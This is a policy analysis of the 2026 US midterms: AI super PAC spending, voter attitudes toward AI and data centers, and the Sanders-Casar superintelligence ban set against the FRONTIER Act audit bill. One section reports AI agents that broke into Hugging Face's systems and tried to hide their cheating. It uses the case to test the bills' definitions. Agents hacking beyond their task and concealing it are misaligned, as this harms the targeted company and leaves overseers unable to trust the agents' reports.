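Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, the same day voters in dozens of towns restricted data centers. By December 1 they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Many of the winners had campaigned against technology companies, and most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed in close races lost. Voters were also angry about prices, the president and a war with Iran, so the results were not necessarily a verdict on AI.

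### Safe seats and win rates

A few days after the vote, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future, the industry's main network, had backed 48 candidates for Congress. Of these, 41 had won and two were in races that were still undecided. Public First, which favors regulation, had backed 17 candidates, and 10 had won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and Public First said it had spent more than $63 million.

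A group can get a high win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, so a rate of 85 percent doesn't necessarily reflect more influence than one of 59 percent. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. Even if its advertisements don't change a single vote, it can expect 42 winners (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5), one more than Leading the Future had in the tally.

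Many of the network's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which buys or rewards loyalty and improves a group's statistics. Her example is Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

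White's *Election results*, a page of her spending tracker, covers primaries in 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs spent money. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of those seats, or 91 percent. But only 72 percent of their money was spent on the winning side, because they spent heavily in some of the races they lost.

Spending on a candidate who is already likely to win can still earn goodwill. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future, spoke after the election of "preserving American innovation and competitiveness," which is close to the network's position. But Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could "destroy our kids." In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and has endorsed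 state AI rules that its donors oppose. The 41 winners therefore cannot all be counted as supporters of the industry's program.

### The races that were in doubt

White also counted the competitive general elections, those that forecasters rated as a toss-up or as only leaning toward one party. By the morning after the vote, news organizations had called twelve such races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. The groups' side lost nine of them. Across the twelve, the groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

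That count combines two industries, and most of the money came from crypto. The Ohio Senate race alone accounts for more than $64 million, about 86 percent of the losing money. The crypto industry spent it trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, as Fairshake had in 2024, but this time Brown won. The count also includes Public First's money as industry money, although Public First and Leading the Future want opposite things.

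The table below leaves out the crypto money. It uses White's figures, except for South Carolina and Montana, where later reports were more complete.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from Leading the Future and an allied committee | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
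| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from the same group | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, from the same group | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall, including an advertisement from the same group | Marshall lost |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint, from Leading the Future | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
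| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First | Evans lost |

All ten named candidates are Republicans, and nine lost. Marques, who had Public First's support instead of the industry's, lost in Alabama even though a new map had made his district more Republican.

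Reports differ on how much the industry spent on Graham, whom Trump had chosen to run for the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. NDTV Profit and White put it at about $4.1 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* identifies the super PACs as American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and Building the Future, a new committee.

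The full amount is probably $4.8 million, since the smaller figures cover only part of the spending. The $4.1 million figure may leave out some of the last purchases. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* mentions over $2 million from American Mission, which would leave up to $2.8 million for the other committee. World Journal's Chinese-language report *加密貨幣產業投入5000萬助選 共和黨仍沒保住俄州、南卡州參院席次* counts only the $1.5 million that Building the Future spent on advertising time.

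Outside South Carolina, Leading the Future avoided close general elections. It spent $27.4 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated that, as of late October, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The midterms were therefore a poor test of whether AI money can win such races.

AI groups also spent little by the standards of this election. White's tracker shows $79 million in super PAC spending by these groups across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. The two networks' own totals are higher, at least $117 million combined, presumably because they include state races and other activities. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, mostly to help Republicans, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

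### Why the industry's candidates lost

A national swing against the president's party explains most of the losses. Trump's approval rating was 38 percent in early exit polls, according to CBS News (2026), the lowest on record for a president at a midterm election. Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. In a later analysis, CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump." Republican spending unrelated to AI did badly too. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its biggest races.

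Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Some campaigns acted as if data centers mattered. In Ohio, advertisers spent nearly $28 million on ads attacking data centers. The Republican Party's Senate committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor hanging around" its candidate's neck there. Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline."

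A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives this view some support. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the people who ran the survey, reports that respondents who opposed a local data center preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 to 25 percent. The link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show which opinion came first. Someone who had already decided by August to vote for a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

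Two other facts suggest the effect was modest. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton both turned against data centers before the election and lost anyway, though voters may have doubted their sincerity. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republican voters opposed a data center in their own community but still voted for Republicans.

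The third explanation is that late advertising persuades very few people whatever its subject. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). A typical experiment compared the voting intentions of randomly chosen voters whom a campaign had contacted, for instance by mail or at their doors, with those of similar voters it had not contacted. For general elections, the best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before the election sometimes changed minds, but the change faded before people voted.

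Party labels help to explain this result. Most voters in a general election already prefer one party, and they rarely learn anything from a leaflet that matters more to them. Candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, and Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in those races. Leading the Future's decision to spend most of its money on primaries would therefore have been sensible even if voters had liked AI. Sledge reports that campaign finance observers saw the network's later caution as a reaction to public hostility, but the network may also have expected its money to achieve less in the general election.

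Building the Future joined the South Carolina race in its last weeks, when this evidence suggests money has the least effect. The evidence is imperfect here because few of the experiments tested television advertising. In a later study of the 2020 presidential race, *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla found that information about Joe Biden had more effect than information about Trump, whom voters knew better. Graham was new to national politics, so advertisements about her may have had more effect than average.

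If late advertising hardly works, the attacks on data centers in Ohio should not have changed many votes either. But Kalla and Broockman found exceptions, including cases where a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Supporting data centers may be that unpopular. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 61 percent of registered voters disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, and 8 percent liked such leaders. An advertisement attacking data centers could therefore work where one praising a candidate who supported them did not.

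### A comparison that would isolate AI

To separate the effect of AI from the national swing, researchers need to compare Republicans who faced the same mood against their party but differed in their connection to AI. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Republicans without AI industry support did 9 points worse than Trump had done in their districts in 2024, and that Republicans with it did 11 points worse in similar districts. The national mood would account for the 9 points, and AI for at most the other 2.

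Even those 2 points might have another cause, because the networks did not choose candidates at random. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Building the Future spent heavily on Graham as her seat began to look vulnerable. Researchers who compared her with a Republican in a safer race might blame the AI money for her weakness, when the network had spent the money because she already looked vulnerable.

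Comparing Graham with other Republicans on the same South Carolina ballot would avoid part of this problem, because the same people voted on all of them on the same day. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, with about 59 percent of the vote, ignoring minor candidates. Graham got 46.5 percent, about 12 points less. If other statewide Republicans fell short of Trump's share by about as much, data centers did little to defeat her. If they fell short by only 6 points, data centers could account for some of the remaining 6, along with everything else voters disliked about her.

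An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could show people pairs of invented candidates whose party, economic policy and position on AI vary at random, and measure how much each feature affects which candidate people choose. They could also vary whether the AI position concerns a local data center or safety tests for frontier models. The results would help safety advocates more than any exit poll, because they would show whether candidates gain votes from the policy the advocates want.

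### What voters meant by AI

The most quoted figure of the election comes from an NBC exit poll, in which 56 percent of voters called the issue "crucial" or a "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Some reports say the question was about "AI and data centers," but *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes it as a question about data centers alone, with 23 percent choosing "crucial" and 33 percent "major." CBS News likewise says "AI data centers" were a major factor for more than half of voters. So the 56 percent may include many people who were thinking only of a data center near their home.

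People can also call any number of issues a major factor. About nine in ten voters called the cost of living one, and about nine in ten said so of government corruption. When CBS News asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

In Pew's poll in the month before the election, 44 percent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy, while the economy ranked first with 84 percent. The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. A voter can therefore sincerely call AI very important and still decide based on another issue.

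Other polls had similar results. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, a Gallup report (Saad, 2026), voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal. All of these polls reminded people of the issues by naming them. Asking people to name the country's most important problem without a list is a harder test of salience, because they have to think of AI themselves.

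The August survey used an open question to ask people why they opposed data centers. Environmental harm was the most common theme, at 28 percent. Another 15 percent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent mentioned utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. This group's views are the closest to those of safety advocates, and one member wanted AI to be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment." Others in the group may have disliked the companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

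Two thirds of voters also told the NBC pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. This figure is about AI itself, so it is better evidence for safety advocates than the 56 percent. But a voter who fears losing her job gives the same answer as one who fears a biological weapon. Either might oppose a data center as a way of opposing AI, and CBS News found that people who expected AI to do harm also opposed having a data center in their community.

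The winning candidates mostly talked about more immediate harms. Andrews ran on a two-year pause in new data centers, more online protection for children, and phone-free schools. Valerie Foushee, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised after the election to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia came closest to the safety advocates' concern when he said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that AI could cause human extinction. Listeners could agree with this criticism of tech executives without supporting any particular test or audit.

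Brad Carson of Public First told Miller and colleagues that the appeal of AI safety to voters would force politicians in both parties to take a critical stance on technology by 2028. The polls support the weaker claim that politicians who back safety rules have little to fear from voters, because voters distrust AI. There is much less evidence that voters would punish a politician who opposed those rules but kept data centers out of town.

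### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Opinion on AI did not clearly divide by party in late 2025. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites a Pew poll in which nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described worries about unchecked AI as widespread and "without an anchor in one party." The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws a few months earlier included Republican governors and Steve Bannon's audience.

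By the fall of 2026, Democratic voters gave AI more weight than Republican voters did. In Pew's poll, 54 percent of voters who preferred Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34 percent of those who preferred Republicans. Part of this 20-point gap has nothing to do with AI, because Democrats gave more weight to most issues in a year when they were angry at the president. Across all 16 issues, they were about 13 points more likely than Republicans to choose "very important," so the gap on AI was only moderately wider than usual.

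On data centers, the parties' voters leaned the same way but not equally strongly.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Call AI very important to their vote (Pew) | 54% | 34% |
| Dislike leaders who support local data centers (Pew) | 75% | 44% |
| Dislike such leaders "a lot" (Pew) | 58% | 26% |
| Like such leaders (Pew) | 5% | 14% |
| Oppose a data center in their own community (August survey) | 76% | 52% |

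In the Pew rows, "Democrats" and "Republicans" refer to people who preferred those parties' candidates. Republicans who disliked leaders friendly to data centers outnumbered those who liked them by three to one, though 42 percent had no feeling either way. The 2025 and 2026 polls used different questions, so comparing them cannot show how far opinion moved.

Politicians were more sharply divided than voters. In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, McHugh, Sutton and colleagues summed up the results as "the techlash is blue," referring to the Democrats' color. Democrats from Texas to Pennsylvania had campaigned against data centers, while Trump had said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should do without them. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, said the new majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

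Several of the Republicans whom Public First backed lost, while its Democrats did better. This is risky for safety advocates. Republicans who might sponsor a safety bill have seen that the network's help may not save them in a bad year. If voters also come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, these Republicans may have to defend themselves in their next primaries. The dispute about AI could then become part of the division between the parties, as Schattschneider would have expected.

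But Republicans have seen that close ties to the industry did not help them. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, thought the Iran war had mattered more to voters but told McHugh and colleagues that the party's association with "runaway AI" was "certainly not helping." Conservatives who had opposed the alliance with technology companies said much the same more angrily. These Republicans may find it easier to win arguments inside their party after a defeat.

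Some cooperation survived the campaign. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. In November two Democrats and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. The caucus soon had more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that its members plan to help write AI bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

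### Sixty votes and a signature

The new majority can investigate AI companies without Republican help, and Senator Ed Markey has promised so many subpoenas that Democrats will need "new forests" for the paper. Legislation is harder, because the 56 Senate Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If five Democrats side with the industry, the rest will need nine Republicans.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," and he advised anyone serious about regulation to build a broad coalition. With 44 Republicans in the Senate, the network can stop a bill without persuading a majority of the new Congress, or even most of the candidates it backed with money. It also had just over $20 million left, which it can use in the 2028 elections.

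Bills the industry wants also need 60 votes in the Senate. The CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets that the crypto industry had sought for years, stalled in September because it fell short of that number, according to IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'*. A law that overrides state AI rules would now need at least 16 Democratic votes, even if every Republican supported it. Until such a law passes, states can keep legislating, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011.

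The Senate could lower the threshold by changing its rules with a simple majority vote. But a bill passed this way would still go to Trump, who has preferred voluntary agreements with AI companies to binding rules. To override a veto, Democrats would need 67 votes in the Senate and, if every member voted, 290 in the House. That means winning over 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

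## Federal bills to ban superintelligence or to audit its developers

The Congress elected in November will inherit two very different proposals for frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department can regulate it. Their proposal came out of the loud public dispute of September 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want developers to report on their models and the largest developers to submit to outside audits. Their bill began as part of a long technical draft.

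### The audit bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill is a standalone version of one part of their June draft, the Great American AI Act.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models would have to publish a report with each new release and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about any critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred.

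Other duties depend on the developer's size. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also need a government-licensed auditor to report at least every six months on whether its safety measures were adequate.

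That second kind of audit closes a gap in California's SB 53, under which a company with a vague framework has little to violate. A yearly compliance check has the same weakness, but the licensed auditor could find that a company's promises were too weak even if it had kept them all.

However, the bill's standard of adequacy is quite permissive. A developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a developer that predicted $2 billion of benefits could argue that the model was acceptable. The damage could fall on anyone, even though much of the benefit would go to the developer's customers and shareholders.

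The developers would choose and pay the licensed auditors, as they do under the White House accord, but the auditors would have more to lose. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give auditors a reason to report every weakness they find. But according to PolicyRisk (2026), they would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

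The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50. SB 1047 would have made the developer responsible for holding back an unreasonably dangerous model, whereas this bill would leave that decision to a cabinet member, who might never use the power under a president who opposed regulation.

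### The ban

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. Developers would also have to stop work, for a time, on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, whatever the system can do.

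The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to take a dangerous system off the internet, change it or disable it.

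| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | Superintelligence: exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of a listed kind |
| Coverage | All superintelligent systems; the pause covers training with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties depend on the developer's revenue and spending |
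| Trigger | The pause starts at once; the ban applies to developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing | A release, an incident, or growth past a size threshold |
| Duty | Stop work, then obtain a charter and approval | Publish reports, disclose incidents and hire auditors |
| Enforcer | A new department, with prison terms of up to 20 years | The Commerce Department, the attorney general and participating states, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day |
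| End date | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when the department is staffed and has rules | The duties continue; the regulator reviews the thresholds at least every two years |

The audit bill would take much longer to have an effect than the ban, which would stop new training on the day it became law. If the audit bill became law on January 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until about the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first auditor got a license that day, very large developers would have another year to hire one, and the first six-month report could arrive at the end of 2028, two years after the bill became law.

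It is hard to predict how long their pause would last, because government departments nearly always have vacancies. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty, while one who wanted the industry to grow could fill the department quickly and approve lenient rules.

### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face agents

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July are a useful test case for the ban, because investigators have described the agents' behavior in detail. Under the ban, a system that met either half of the definition of superintelligence would be illegal.

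To apply the first half of the definition, regulators need a list of domains and a human to compare the system with. Suppose they choose ten domains, and the agents beat an average adult in eight of them but a leading specialist in only three. The definition that Stan reports does not specify which of these people to use for the comparison, so the agents could count as superintelligent or fall far short.

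The second half is easier to apply in this case. Being able to break into one company is far from being able to disempower humanity, so the agents almost certainly do not qualify. A more capable system would be harder to judge because nobody can safely test whether it could do so, and regulators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests.

The agents might still be illegal under another part of the bill. Roll Call reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces a press release in which Casar said the bill would also halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans."

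*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, lists unauthorized hacking separately, among the dangerous capabilities whose removal the department would supervise. So neither speeding up AI research nor breaking into a secured system seems to make a system superintelligent under the bill. The sponsors treat speeding up AI research as grounds for a halt and hacking as a fault that a company has to fix.

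Which systems the precursor rule covers depends on whether a system needs one of the listed characteristics or all of them. Roll Call joins its examples with "or," and Casar described separate capabilities that the bill would halt, so one is probably enough. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face agents tried to hide their cheating, so they would then qualify. If a system needed every characteristic, the agents would probably be legal, since hiding their cheating does not show that they could design a weapon.

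The choice would affect far more than these agents. Suppose three characteristics each occur independently in half of all advanced models. A rule that requires at least one of them would cover 87.5 percent of the models, compared with 12.5 percent for a rule that requires all three.

Read literally, the any-one rule would prohibit most of the leading models of 2026. A model that can bluff at poker can deceive humans, and a programming agent that can edit its own instructions can arguably modify its functions. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the technology's potential for medicine. His statement could be true if small and specialized systems stayed legal, even if the rule banned the general-purpose models that most people use. The new department could avoid banning those models by defining deception more narrowly.

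The FRONTIER Act already has a narrower definition. It counts deception as a critical safety incident if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it.

Under that bill, the Hugging Face attack would have triggered the 72-hour reporting deadline, because loss of control also counts as a critical safety incident, however little damage it causes. But the bill does not define "loss of control," so a company could argue that an agent had merely misunderstood its task. Federal agencies published a usable definition of a control incident in October, which the Under Secretary could use. The duty to report would not have prevented the attack, but a licensed auditor examining OpenAI's internal models might have noticed that the test was badly isolated.

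The ban's sponsors also made their definition more precise. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A chatbot that equaled an ordinary person at many tasks might have counted as superintelligent under that wording. In the press release twenty days later, a system had to exceed human performance in "most domains" to qualify. The sponsors revised their demand after making it public, which is some evidence against Leicht's claim that public demands are hard to change.

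### Dangerous systems below the thresholds

Both bills also use a compute threshold, which avoids arguments about what intelligence is but misses some dangers. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, applies here too. A model trained only on biological data could help design a pathogen with far less computing than a general-purpose model needs. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for biology to address this. The FRONTIER Act would miss such a model both because it falls below the compute threshold and because the act covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks.

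Better training methods could also let developers train dangerous general-purpose models with less computing than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Suppose that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, and that a model able to plan a serious cyberattack requires 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. In two years it would require 10<sup>26</sup>, and a developer could avoid the Act entirely by using slightly less. The ban's pause would cover a model with that ability for more than five years (log<sub>2</sub> 40 ≈ 5.3).

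A lower threshold gains this time by covering many more harmless models. The best models in 2024 used roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the pause would apply to systems about as large as those millions of people had been using for two years without a catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. It also requires her to set the threshold so that it includes models that pose catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't. If smaller models become dangerous, she can't include them without a new law. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking powers as narrow, and the ban on lowering the threshold probably reassured legislators who feared that a regulator would expand its own reach.

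The size thresholds could also exclude a company that intends to build superintelligence before selling any product. A developer counts as "large" only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would not qualify unless its affiliates had enough revenue. It would need no safety framework or auditor, and it would not have to publish a report until it gave the model to outsiders. Until then, its only duty would be to disclose incidents.

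The FRONTIER Act may also burden small developers, because it counts the original training run toward the total when somebody fine-tunes an existing model. A university team that slightly modified a very large open model could therefore become a frontier developer under the act. It would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, though it would be too small to need audits.

### What the bills took from earlier proposals

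The ban grew out of public statements that contained no legal definitions. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. In 2025 a shorter statement, whose signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Sanders cited both in his March 2026 bill on data centers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

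The 2025 statement would have allowed the prohibition to end only after there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in." The Sanders and Casar bill kept the prohibition but dropped both conditions, making the ban permanent. A later Congress could still repeal it, but the law would not specify what evidence should justify repeal. The sponsors instead allowed the temporary pause to end once a department has staff and rules. That condition is much easier to check than scientific consensus, but meeting it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

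The sponsors also added provisions that a statement doesn't need, such as an enforcer, penalties and a foreign policy. The State Department would help seek international agreements, and the sponsors want export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. The summary compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," a company that broke the law could lose its authorization to operate.

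Representative Brad Sherman consulted Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on his AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, according to Sherman's office. The book argues for stopping the development of superintelligence, but Sherman called any future pause unlikely. He also complained that companies do almost no research on catastrophic risks.

The FRONTIER Act draws more on state law. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, using the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion and likewise covering models that evade control. It also keeps SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and its requirement for published safety frameworks. The bill would restore the outside audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53, and would also require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor.

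The FRONTIER Act's penalties are also stronger. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, but the FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation, so a company that ignored one duty for a year could owe $365 million. A company near the bottom of the "very large" category might spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so that would be a serious sum for it, but a company that spends ten times as much could bear it.

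A rival bill would combine government testing with some of the ban's vocabulary. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) a year before the ban bill. It would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems, and its daily fines would start at $1 million, the FRONTIER Act's maximum. Congress Docket reports that the bill also uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but lets the energy secretary propose another definition for Congress to approve. Because that definition could be broader, Hawley's threshold would be easier to correct than the FRONTIER Act's.

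Hawley's bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can operate on its own for long periods, so an expert chatbot that only answered questions would be less likely to qualify. The two bills could therefore classify the same system differently, and a voter's support for "a law on superintelligence" would not show which bill they preferred.

### Whether a simple ban is harder to evade

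Defenders of the ban can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that an audit law leaves many decisions to the companies. A developer writes its own framework, chooses its auditor, estimates the benefits of its model, and can dispute each finding while it continues training. A prohibition leaves less to negotiate, and Austria's ban on nuclear electricity showed how effective one can be. Casar made a related point about the companies' voluntary commitments, telling reporters that following an industry's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

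Their argument works better for the pause than for the permanent ban. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much equipment. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would take about 29 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a hundred would take about eight years. Inspectors could look for buildings with thousands of chips and ask what the chips were being used for, without having to decide whether the model was smarter than a person.

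Austria's officials could see whether a reactor was running, but nobody can recognize superintelligence that way. Under the permanent ban, a company could always argue that its system exceeded humans in slightly less than half of all domains. Losing that argument could mean prison. Tom's Guide reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals, so an executive who ignored strong warning signs could not just plead ignorance. A jury would still need to know whether the system had crossed the ban's threshold.

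A ban in the United States alone could also fail because companies could move abroad and foreign developers could continue. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Export controls on chips would slow foreign developers, but they would not stop a country that already had enough computing power. An audit law is less likely to drive companies abroad because it costs them less.

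Some company employees accept the drawbacks of a ban. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called the most likely outcome of current development "an existential catastrophe for humanity," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). For somebody who believes that, a vague and overly broad ban is better than a precise audit that stops too little. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach." Safety advocates therefore disagree with each other about the choice, as well as with the industry.

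### Trahan's November rewrite

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws that placed new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It could have overridden SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit requirement. States would have kept their powers over matters such as protecting consumers and minors, BillTrack50 reports.

In November Trahan began rewriting the bill to let stricter state laws stand. Lawyers call this floor preemption because the federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed. If the bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, a state could shorten the deadline to 24 hours but not extend it to a week.

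This change would partly fill the gaps left by the thresholds. A state could apply its own audit rule to a developer that spends billions of dollars without selling anything, or to models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A large state might then raise the standard nationally, since a company that has to audit its models for California may find it simplest to follow the same rule everywhere. But companies would have to follow several sets of rules, and a state could copy the ban's vaguest definitions into its own law.

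Trahan also added rules on AI systems that improve AI. Casar had told reporters in September that the ban targeted this process, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A company could use such a system for months without releasing it, so rules that apply only at release would come too late. The July bill already covered risks from internal models in general, but more specific rules could specify what developers should measure, such as how much research a model does without a person checking it.

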